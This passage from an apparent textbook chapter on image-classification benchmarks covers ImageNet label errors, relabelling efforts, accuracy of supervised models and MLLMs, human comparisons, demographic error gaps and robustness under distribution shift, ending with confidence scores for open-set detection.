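| A part and its whole | the space bar of a keyboard | both classes |
| A narrower and a broader class | an agaric, which is a mushroom | both classes |
| Near-synonyms | laptop and notebook computer | one of them, and either counts as correct |
| One object with two valid classes | a woollen cardigan | "cardigan" and "wool" |
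| An imitation | a toy gun | the class of the thing it imitates, marked "rendition" |
| An object in a mirror | a television reflected in the barbershop | "television", marked "reflection" |
| Look-alike species | a sidewinder with the label "Saharan horned viper" | "sidewinder" alone |

The organisers used WordNet to ensure that no class contained another, but WordNet's hierarchy leaves out many relations between things. An African elephant is also a "tusker" and a bathtub is also a "tub", but the list has all four as separate classes. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes with problems of this kind. OpenCLIP correctly classified 73.5 per cent of the validation images in these classes, compared with 86.6 per cent in the rest.

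In everyday language, people no longer distinguish between laptops and notebook computers. OpenCLIP assigned 44.6 per cent of the training images labelled "laptop" to "notebook computer" and 35.8 per cent to "laptop". The list also has two classes for sunglasses. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses.

The snakes are difficult for another reason. The North American sidewinder and the Saharan horned viper have evolved to look almost the same, so the annotators could not rely on appearance. They identified the snake with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. No classifier receives that information. For other pictures, annotators lack even this kind of help. White cream on skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and Volkov and colleagues say that one can only guess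 from whether the background shows a beach or a festival.

### Relabelling the validation images

Several teams had already tried to repair the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used six models to propose classes for each validation image. If all six models agreed with the old label, the team kept it without further checks. For the other 24,889 images, five people per task saw up to eight proposed classes at once and judged whether each was present, so they could compare "quill" with "feather boa" instead of confirming "quill" alone. The resulting set, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which had no label after this process.

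Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked only the 5,440 images whose labels conflicted most with a trained network's probabilities. They showed each image to five Mechanical Turk workers. For 2,916 images, or 5.8 per cent of the validation set, fewer than three workers accepted the original label. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the other images, and this kind of search misses a wrong label that the network also predicts.

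The corrected labels often differ between studies. Kisel and colleagues found that 57.2 per cent of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but all the reviewing studies gave identical labels for only 33 per cent of the set. Each team had its own rules for ambiguous classes, so work on ReImageNet began with the class definitions.

The researchers trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50. None was an expert in the animals or objects on the list, though the group included dog and car enthusiasts. A lead annotator stayed for the whole project. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the researchers divided them into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group. Before labelling any images, an annotator looked through the photographs of a whole group, wrote a working definition for each class, and discussed unclear ones with the researchers. The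 original workers had started from a definition and checked pictures against it. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to see whether their labels agreed.

To help the annotators, a detector called OWLv2 proposed five boxes for each image, and OpenCLIP listed the image's 20 best-matching classes with example pictures. For animals, the annotators also consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs.

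The team expected to write the guidelines once but had to revise them repeatedly. At first, annotators had to label every object from the list. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only by zooming in, such as a minivan in a photograph of a balloon or a sock in one of a fountain. The labels came to depend on how hard each person looked, so the team limited them to objects that stand out on first viewing. Questions about toys and mirrors led the team to add the attributes. Annotators are now going through the images a second time with the final rules and suggestions from multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which accept images and answer in text. The team expects only small changes from this pass.

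### How many labels are wrong

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12 per cent of the original labels are incorrect, that 33.3 per cent of the images have several valid classes, and that 3.8 per cent contain nothing on the list of classes. Readers can use their counts for the separate categories to see how these figures relate.

| Valid classes in the image | Old label is among them | Old label is not among them |
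|---|---|---|
| one | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| none | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, or 12.1 per cent of 50,000. The 12 per cent therefore includes the 3.8 per cent of images that show no listed class. Without those images, 4,150 wrong labels remain, or 8.3 per cent of the 50,000. Only 57.4 per cent of the validation images have exactly one valid class and the right label for it, although the definition of image classification assumes that all of them do.

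The 33.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the labelling instructions. ReaL found several valid classes in 14.9 per cent of images, and two other relabelling projects found 18.3 and 21.6 per cent. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original rule of labelling everything. The error rate also depends on how the team handled class names that clearly did not match the photographs. They preferred to rename the class and keep the images, so pictures that are wrong only by WordNet's definition need not count as errors.

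### Accuracy under the old and the new labels

If an image has several valid classes, top-1 accuracy needs a new rule. Beyer and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is any of the valid classes:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \big[\,p_i \in L_i\,\big],$$

where $I$ is the set of test images, $p_i$ is the class with the highest score for image $i$, $L_i$ is the set of valid classes, and the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For the whippet in the golf cart, both "whippet" and "golf cart" are now correct. Volkov and colleagues use the same rule, add near-synonyms to $L_i$, and leave out the 1,886 images without a valid class. The scoring is more lenient than before, so the new figures are not comparable with a decade of published results.

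They tested three kinds of model: supervised classifiers, trained on labelled ImageNet images; vision-language models, which compare the image with the class names; and MLLMs, whose free-text answers they matched to the nearest class name. All the figures below are for the same 48,114 images.

| Model | Kind | Old labels | New labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | MLLM | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
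| Qwen3-VL | MLLM | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | MLLM | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 |
| SigLIP | vision-language | 84.9% | 87.9% | +3.0 |
| SigLIP2-g | vision-language | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | vote of similar training images | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.1 |

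The order at the top does not change, but the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 to 13.7 points.

Relabeling the validation images raises a model's accuracy when its answer was valid but missing from the original labels, and lowers it when its answer matched a wrong label. Supervised models match wrong labels more often because they learn to repeat the regular mistakes of the labeling procedure, which produced both the training and validation labels.

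The published figures allow a rough check of this for EVA-02, which matched the old label on about 43,940 images. It was right on about 27,800 images whose only valid class was the old label, and on about 14,770 images with several valid classes that included the old label. Even if all these answers matched the old label, the remaining 1,370 or so matches must come from the 4,150 images whose old label was wrong. EVA-02 therefore gave the wrong label on at least about a third of those images. Some of these will be look-alike pairs such as the two snakes, which any model may confuse. Still, GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02 on the images with a wrong label, although EVA-02 was far ahead wherever the old label was valid. GPT-5.4 was right on 46.1 per cent of the wrongly labelled images with one valid class and 40.2 per cent of those with several, compared with 35.6 and 29.8 per cent for EVA-02.

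Supervised models also learn which of several valid classes is likely to be the label. Beyer and colleagues compared them with an imaginary classifier that picks one of the valid classes at random. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard as well, and on these the classifier would match the label 29.9 per cent of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched it 71.1 per cent of the time. It must have learned some difference between photographs found by searching for desktop computers and photographs found by searching for monitors. Learning this difference raises a model's accuracy under the old scoring but gives it no advantage under the new scoring.

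MLLMs gain more partly because they made more errors to begin with. ResNet-50, which is supervised but much weaker than EVA-02, went from 76.1 to 82.9 per cent under ReaL (partly because ReaL leaves out the discarded images). But DINOv3 and SigLIP2-g started within 0.3 points of each other, and SigLIP2-g gained almost twice as much. DINOv3 learns its features without labels, but in this test it got its classes from the labels of the 11 most similar training images, so the old labels still affected its answers.

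Cleaner training labels also improve accuracy. Beyer and colleagues removed the training images whose labels conflicted with a strong model's prediction, about a tenth of the total, and trained a ResNet-50 with sigmoid outputs on the rest. After 900 passes through the data, its accuracy on the old validation labels was 78.5 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent for the standard method after the same number of passes.

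### How far to trust the new labels

The annotators need software suggestions to do their work, but the suggestions may also influence the labels. Annotators can more easily overlook an object that no model suggested, and they may give an ambiguous object the class that a model suggested. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they hid which model made each suggestion. The risk matters for the comparison above because the suggestions came from a vision-language model and later from MLLMs, the kinds of model that gained most.

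An earlier result makes it unlikely that the MLLM suggestions explain the whole pattern. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports results on new labels for 625 classes, made before MLLMs became part of the routine checking. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1, though the scoring was even more lenient because any answer counted as correct for images with no valid class. OpenCLIP's suggestions were present in both rounds, and their effect on vision-language models is unknown.

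The suggestions also helped annotators find mistakes in their labels. When GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs on difficult images, the annotators looked again. They adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half the cases, and kept their original label in the rest.

The relabelling has other limits. The annotators all have a European background, were not wildlife experts, and had to look up some unfamiliar objects, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Middle East. An error in one of their definitions affects every image of that class. They relabelled only the validation set and fitted their definitions to its photographs, so "canoe" and similar classes may still mean something else in the training set. Several newer test sets reuse ImageNet's classes and some of their errors.

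Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the overall ranking of models unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, large networks matched the corrected labels less often than small ones did, because they had reproduced the systematic labelling errors more closely. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 per cent, so a company whose data has more label errors than ImageNet could choose the wrong model without noticing.

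### Classes for people, and a class that Google removed

Relabelling images cannot correct a poorly chosen list of classes. ImageNet-1k's makers chose to include 120 breeds of dog and a class for the iPod, but only three classes for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), although people are common in the pictures. When the ImageNet team blurred the faces in 2021, it found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images (17%).

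The full ImageNet included 2,832 of WordNet's synsets for people. In 2019 Kate Crawford, a researcher, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, published *Excavating AI*, an essay on these categories. They found photographs of strangers labeled with nouns such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac". A portrait can't show that somebody steals compulsively, but searching for images of a noun and asking workers to confirm them produces a label anyway. An accompanying website, ImageNet Roulette, showed visitors which of these nouns a classifier would assign to their own portraits. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) extends the criticism to how ImageNet's makers obtained the images, and calls the dataset a pyrrhic victory for computer vision.

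ImageNet's own team largely accepted the point about the categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 2,832 person categories and judged 1,593 to be potentially offensive. They found that 1,081 of the remaining 1,239 had names that don't bring a clear picture to mind. That left 158, of which 139 had more than 100 images. In 2021 the team removed 2,702 of the person categories from the full ImageNet.

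Google had to make a similar decision about a product in use. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. Removing a class prevents that one answer, but it does not by itself change the features that led to the confusion, and it makes photographs of real gorillas impossible to find by name. When the magazine *Wired* tested the service in January 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures, searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. *The New York Times* repeated the test in May 2023, and Google Photos still could not find a gorilla. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

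## What test accuracy measures and how it changes on new images

Test accuracy estimates a probability, namely the chance that a classifier's answer will match the label on one more image from the same source. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of images $x$ and labels $y$, and $f(x)$ is the class that the network returns, the true error is

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x) \neq y\big].$$

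Researchers cannot directly compute a network's error rate on new images, so they estimate it from the share of wrong answers on a test set of $N$ images. If the network's builders did not use the test set, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points either way on 50,000 images and about 1.9 on 1,000 images.

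Test images should not appear in the training set, but 797 of ImageNet's validation images do. Training on these copies hardly affects the overall result. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) removed the copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50. Accuracy on the whole validation set stayed at 76.0 per cent. The duplicated images had all been labelled differently in the two sets, and accuracy on them rose from 26.9 to 40.2 per cent.

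### The record from 2012 to 2026

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, and found a top-1 accuracy of 56.5 per cent on the ImageNet-1k validation images. PNASNet, the best network of 2018, reached 82.9 per cent. By 2022 CoCa, a Google model also trained on captioned images, had reached 91.0 per cent.

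Progress then almost stopped. EVA-02, a 2023 network, still led a widely used public leaderboard when Volkov and colleagues tested it in 2026. It scored 91.3 per cent on the old labels, but that figure excludes images that show no listed class, so it isn't strictly a new record. Some of the earlier progress was only in matching the labels. Beyer and colleagues found in 2020 that the gains of then-recent networks were substantially smaller on labels they had reassessed.

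### Comparisons with people

Claims that networks classify images better than people began with a test of just two people. In 2014 the ImageNet contest's organisers gave each of them the full list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent. GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, had an error of 6.8 per cent on the same images. The other person practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0 per cent on 258, often because they had not thought of the right class. The first person's 5.1 per cent became known as human performance, and in early 2015 Microsoft researchers announced that their network had beaten it, with an error of 4.94 per cent.

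Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, made a more careful comparison with five people, all co-authors. They practised on images outside the test with immediate feedback, drilled on single groups of classes, such as terriers or monkeys, and wrote a guide to 431 classes. Each then labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built in the same way. They could consult the guide and 100 training pictures per class, and took a median of 26 seconds per image. An answer counted as correct if it named any valid class in the picture.

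| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| FixRes, the best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The best network beat two of the five people on the ImageNet images but none of them on inanimate objects. There were ten images that all five people mislabeled, and nine of those showed dogs. Three of the five people had helped check the labels of the ImageNet images but then did not look at them for six months. Person E, who had the highest score on ImageNet, had never seen the images before.

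Two years later, networks had passed the best of the five people. Vasudevan and colleagues scored person E's answers and two newer networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with updated labels. Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several trained networks, was right on 98.6 per cent and person E on 97.4. On images of objects, person E was still ahead by 99.0 to 98.8 per cent, a difference of about one image. The updated labels probably favour the networks a little, because the reviewers had checked the networks' apparent mistakes and accepted many as valid.

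### How serious the remaining errors are

Accuracy counts all errors equally, whether the network confuses two breeds of white sheepdog or mistakes a dog for a golf cart. To find out which kind of error remains in an accurate model, Vasudevan and colleagues had five reviewers examine every apparent mistake made by ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5 per cent. ViT-3B appeared to be wrong on 676 of the 20,000 validation images they used, for which Shankar's team had already recorded all known valid classes.

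The reviewers decided that in 298 of these cases the answer was valid, the picture was unclear or the label was faulty. In one case, the network had classified a yellow car with no sign on it as a "taxi". A reviewer recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

That left 378 mistakes. The reviewers called 155 of them major, meaning that someone who knew the class definitions would find the label obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. Major mistakes occurred in fewer than one in every hundred images. Of the 378 mistakes, 64 per cent were confusions between similar classes. In another 14 per cent, the picture showed something not on the list that resembles a listed class, such as a chinchilla labelled as a hamster. In the rest, the network had apparently inferred an object from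 its surroundings, or the picture showed an unusual example of a class.

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program to sort errors in this way and applied it to 962 networks. The program first discards answers that were marked wrong but are valid. It then checks the remaining errors against a series of explanations, starting with the mildest: the two classes are easy to confuse, the object belongs to no listed class but resembles one, the object is an unusual example of its class, or the wrong class often appears in the same pictures as the right one. An error that fits none of these counts as severe.

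More accurate networks made fewer severe errors, and severe errors made up a smaller share of their mistakes. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast once accuracy exceeded 93 per cent. At equal accuracy, networks trained on larger datasets made fewer severe errors. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no significant difference in the share of major mistakes between ViT-3B (40.7 per cent) and Greedy Soups (35.7 per cent), but such a trend would be easy to miss when comparing two similarly accurate networks.

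The program sorts mistakes only roughly. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, it left unexplained 62 that the human reviewers had explained, and it gave the same type as the reviewers for 73 per cent of the others. It also treats a mistake as explained if the two confused classes often appear together, so an answer that looks obviously wrong to a person may not be classed as severe.

### Rare classes and false alarms

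The accuracy of a yes/no classifier is a poor guide to how often its "yes" answers are correct. Suppose a golf-cart detector answers "yes" for 95 per cent of pictures with a golf cart (its sensitivity) and "no" for 95 per cent of pictures without one (its specificity). On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of picture, 95 per cent of its "yes" answers are correct.

Now install it in a car park where only 1 per cent of images show a golf cart. Of 10,000 images, 100 show one, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, or 16 per cent. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that show a golf cart,

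$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

The detector's accuracy is 95 per cent in both places. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99 per cent for half of its alarms in the car park to be correct. The builder can usually reach that specificity by raising the score required for an alarm, but the detector will then miss more golf carts.

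### Errors by group

A model with good average accuracy can also do very poorly on pictures of some people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin type.

| Program | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
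|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 at Face++ and 17.0 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. This suggests that the publicity led the three named companies to reduce their errors, although they now knew which kind of photographs to expect.

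In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of household items from 54 countries. Error rates were about 10 percentage points higher for households earning less than $50 a month than for those earning more than $3,500. The same item can look different in different homes. Soap, for example, is often a bar in poorer homes and a pump bottle in richer ones.

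### ImageNetV2: the same recipe, new photographs

The record scores from AlexNet to EVA-02 all come from the same 50,000 validation images, which researchers had used for years to choose between designs. To test whether the scores would hold on new photographs, Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images in the same 1,000 classes. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo site (Flickr), uploads from a similar period, and the same instructions for Mechanical Turk workers.

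Every network was less accurate on the new images. Top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent for PNASNet, from 78.3 to 67.0 for ResNet-152 and from 56.5 to 44.0 for AlexNet. The best network of 2018 had about the same top-5 accuracy on the new images as the 2013 contest winner had in the contest.

To separate the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error on the old test set $S$ and the error on the new one $S'$ into three parts:

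$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last part is chance, which accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. The first is the effect of tuning networks on the old test images. If tuning were the main cause, later networks should have lost more, since they came after more years of it. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the networks, the new accuracy was close to

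$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old images brought a little more than one point on the new ones. That leaves the middle part, a difference between the two sources of images. Recht and colleagues found that they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photographs.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this difference to a statistical error. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted each image as an example of its class. With only a few workers per image, some doubtful pictures get a high share by luck. The new pool contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, so more of them were accepted, making the new test set harder than intended. After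 correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) still calls the drop unexplained, but that now seems true only of the remaining 3.6 points.

The five people in Shankar and colleagues' study scored within one point of their original accuracy on the new images, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points. The networks' loss was smaller than the usual 11 points because the study accepted any valid class as correct, which means that part of the original drop came from images with several valid classes. FixRes still lost 5.9 points, even though it had trained on a billion Instagram photographs.

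### ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

ImageNetV2 was an attempt to change nothing. Other test sets change one thing on purpose, and many networks lose far more on them.

To build the ObjectNet test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which way to turn each object, where to stand and which room to use. The pictures therefore include chairs lying on their backs and kitchen utensils on beds. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. On those 113 classes, networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Background and viewpoint both contribute to this drop.

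ImageNet-C changes the quality of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 kinds of damage, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The standard score divides a network's error $E$ for each kind of damage $c$, summed over the strengths $s$, by AlexNet's:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

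Lower scores are better on this measure, which sets AlexNet's score at 100 per cent. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 per cent. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026), a convolutional network with 57 million weights scores 42.5 per cent, about the same as an older network with 99 million.

ImageNet-R (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) tests changes in style with 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1 per cent of ordinary photographs in these classes but 36.1 per cent of the renditions. The 57-million-weight network of 2026 reaches 54.5 per cent on the renditions, so ordinary training on ImageNet still leaves a large gap.

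The validation set contains some toys and drawings, which Volkov and colleagues marked during their relabelling. All ten models they tested were less accurate on the 410 of these that had a single valid class. EfficientNetV2 fell from 88.8 to 79.0 per cent and EVA-02 from 91.5 to 87.3, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 77.9 to 75.6. With 410 images, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

### Accuracy on the line, and above it

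The formula for ImageNetV2 is one case of a wider pattern. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 networks. On several test sets of new photographs, a network's accuracy depended largely on its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, whatever its design.

The relation is slightly curved when accuracy is plotted in percentages. Recht and colleagues tested one classifier that predates the neural networks and scored 35.1 per cent on the old images. Their formula predicts 18.8 per cent for it on ImageNetV2, but it scored 24.1. The fit improves if each accuracy is first converted with the probit function, which gives the point on a bell curve below which that share of the area lies. On this scale, a line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 25.3 per cent for the same classifier. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021),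 Miller, Taori and colleagues used the probit scale and found close linear relations for other kinds of pictures, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Among the exceptions was a collection of tissue scans from several hospitals, where networks with nearly equal accuracy on scans from the familiar hospitals differed widely on scans from a new one.

If most networks lie on a line, a useful question about any new one is whether it lies above it. Taori and colleagues called this distance effective robustness:

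$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new images that the line predicts from the accuracy on the old ones. Hardly any of the 204 networks had much of it. Methods that helped against artificial damage, like that in ImageNet-C, generally did not help on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, though only by a few points.

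CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first large exception. It learned from 400 million captioned web images and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
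| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

For an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2 per cent, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 64.4 per cent on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 matches this prediction almost exactly, while CLIP exceeds it by 5.7 points, a margin called effective robustness. OpenAI also trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labels. This raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the other test sets, so CLIP lost much of its effective robustness.

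CLIP differed from earlier networks in its training data and its use of language, and researchers disagreed about which made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original Flickr captions for about 460,000 ImageNet training images, then trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary labels. The model trained on captions was no more robust than the other. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from its more varied training images.

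One possible reason is that a web-sized collection contains pictures much like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) removed the images that most resembled the test images from a large web dataset, until the rest were no closer to them than ImageNet's own training images are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images kept most of its advantage. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on renditions dropped sharply when all renditions were removed from its training data, leaving only natural photographs. Both results make sense if a network needs to have seen sketches in general but not the particular sketches in the test. On that reading, ImageNet-R mostly tests CLIP on styles it saw in training, while those styles are new to a ResNet-50.

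### Label errors in the newer test sets

These test sets also have wrong labels, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Volkov and colleagues estimated how common these label errors are using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes. Among the images on which both models gave the same answer, they counted how often that answer conflicted with the label. To allow for cases in which both models are wrong, they repeated the count on ImageNet-1k with their own corrected labels, using only the classes in the newer test set. If the conflict rate was higher on the newer test set, they attributed the difference to label errors.

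| Test set | Images | Models agree | Conflict with its labels | Conflict with corrected ImageNet labels | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its makers chose because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. Volkov and colleagues also tested a set of sketches and a set of animals against unusual backgrounds. Across all six sets, the rate of conflict was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on ImageNet-1k, and they present this as evidence that the newer sets amplify ImageNet's label errors. The ratio doesn't support that claim. The ImageNet-1k rate comes from the corrected labels, so it measures how often the two models are wrong together and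 leaves out the 12 per cent of original labels that Volkov and colleagues judged incorrect.

The counts of label errors are presented as lower bounds, on the assumption that the two models are wrong together equally often on both sets of images. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose difficult images. If the models share more mistakes there, the estimate is too high. An image with two valid classes can also count as a label error if the newer set records only one of them. On the other hand, the method misses every wrong label on images where the two models disagree.

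Label errors could matter a good deal for ImageNetV2, where 436 images are 4.4 per cent of the set and the typical drop is only 11 points. But the networks still lost 5 to 8 points after Shankar and colleagues had checked the labels of both sets by hand. Label errors can explain much less on ImageNet-R. Both models gave the labelled class for about 21,500 of the 30,000 renditions, or 72 per cent, so at least that many labels are probably right, yet ResNet-50 gave the labelled class for only 36 per cent.

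## Confidence, and images that show none of the classes

Accuracy describes a classifier's answers to a whole set of test images, but someone using the classifier may have to decide whether to trust a single answer. Researchers call the probability of the returned class the classifier's confidence, and they often use it to answer three separate questions: whether the returned class is right, whether the classifier is right on about 87 per cent of the images where its confidence is 0.87, and whether the image shows any class on the list at all.

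Standard training and testing leave out the last question. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) describes the usual setting as one in which training and test images share the same classes. This is called the closed-set assumption, and it means that every image the classifier receives belongs to a class on its list. Even ImageNet's validation set breaks this assumption, since 3.8 per cent of its images show no listed class. Open-set recognition drops the assumption, so a classifier for dogs, cats and golf carts must tell these three apart and also reject a horse. Out-of-distribution detection only requires a program to flag images from a different source than the training images, such as horses, drawings or random noise.

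Many classifiers decline to answer when their confidence is low. Geng and colleagues point out that this alone is not open-set recognition, because the method was made for images that are ambiguous between known classes, such as a dog that might be a cat. A classifier whose classes are cat and dog rejects a picture of a horse only if its confidence happens to be low.

In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden (2018) describes how he and his colleagues at the company Jetpac used to hand visitors a phone running AlexNet. When visitors pointed it at their own faces, it output "oxygen mask" or "seat belt", since the training photographs for those classes usually showed faces too. When they pointed it at a plate, it output "toilet seat". According to Warden, the list had no class for plates, and a toilet was the most similar white, round object. Years later, an app for diagnosing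 plant diseases worked well on leaves but classified a computer keyboard as a damaged crop.

### Three scores for a photograph of a horse

Suppose the dog, cat and golf-cart classifier receives a photograph of a horse and outputs logits of -8, -9 and -6. All three are low, but golf cart's is the highest, so the classifier answers "golf cart". The table compares this photograph with the earlier one of a dog beside a golf cart.

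| | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (dog, cat, golf cart) | 3, 1, -1 | -8, -9, -6 |
| Answer | dog | golf cart |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Maximum logit | 3 | -6 |
| Log of the summed exponentials | 3.1 | -5.8 |

The confidence is the maximum softmax probability, which hardly differs between the two images here. The maximum logit differs by 9. The last row uses all the logits, and its negative is the energy score, so a high energy indicates an unfamiliar image. A program can use any of the three to detect unfamiliar images, by setting a threshold and rejecting images on the wrong side of it.

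The three scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

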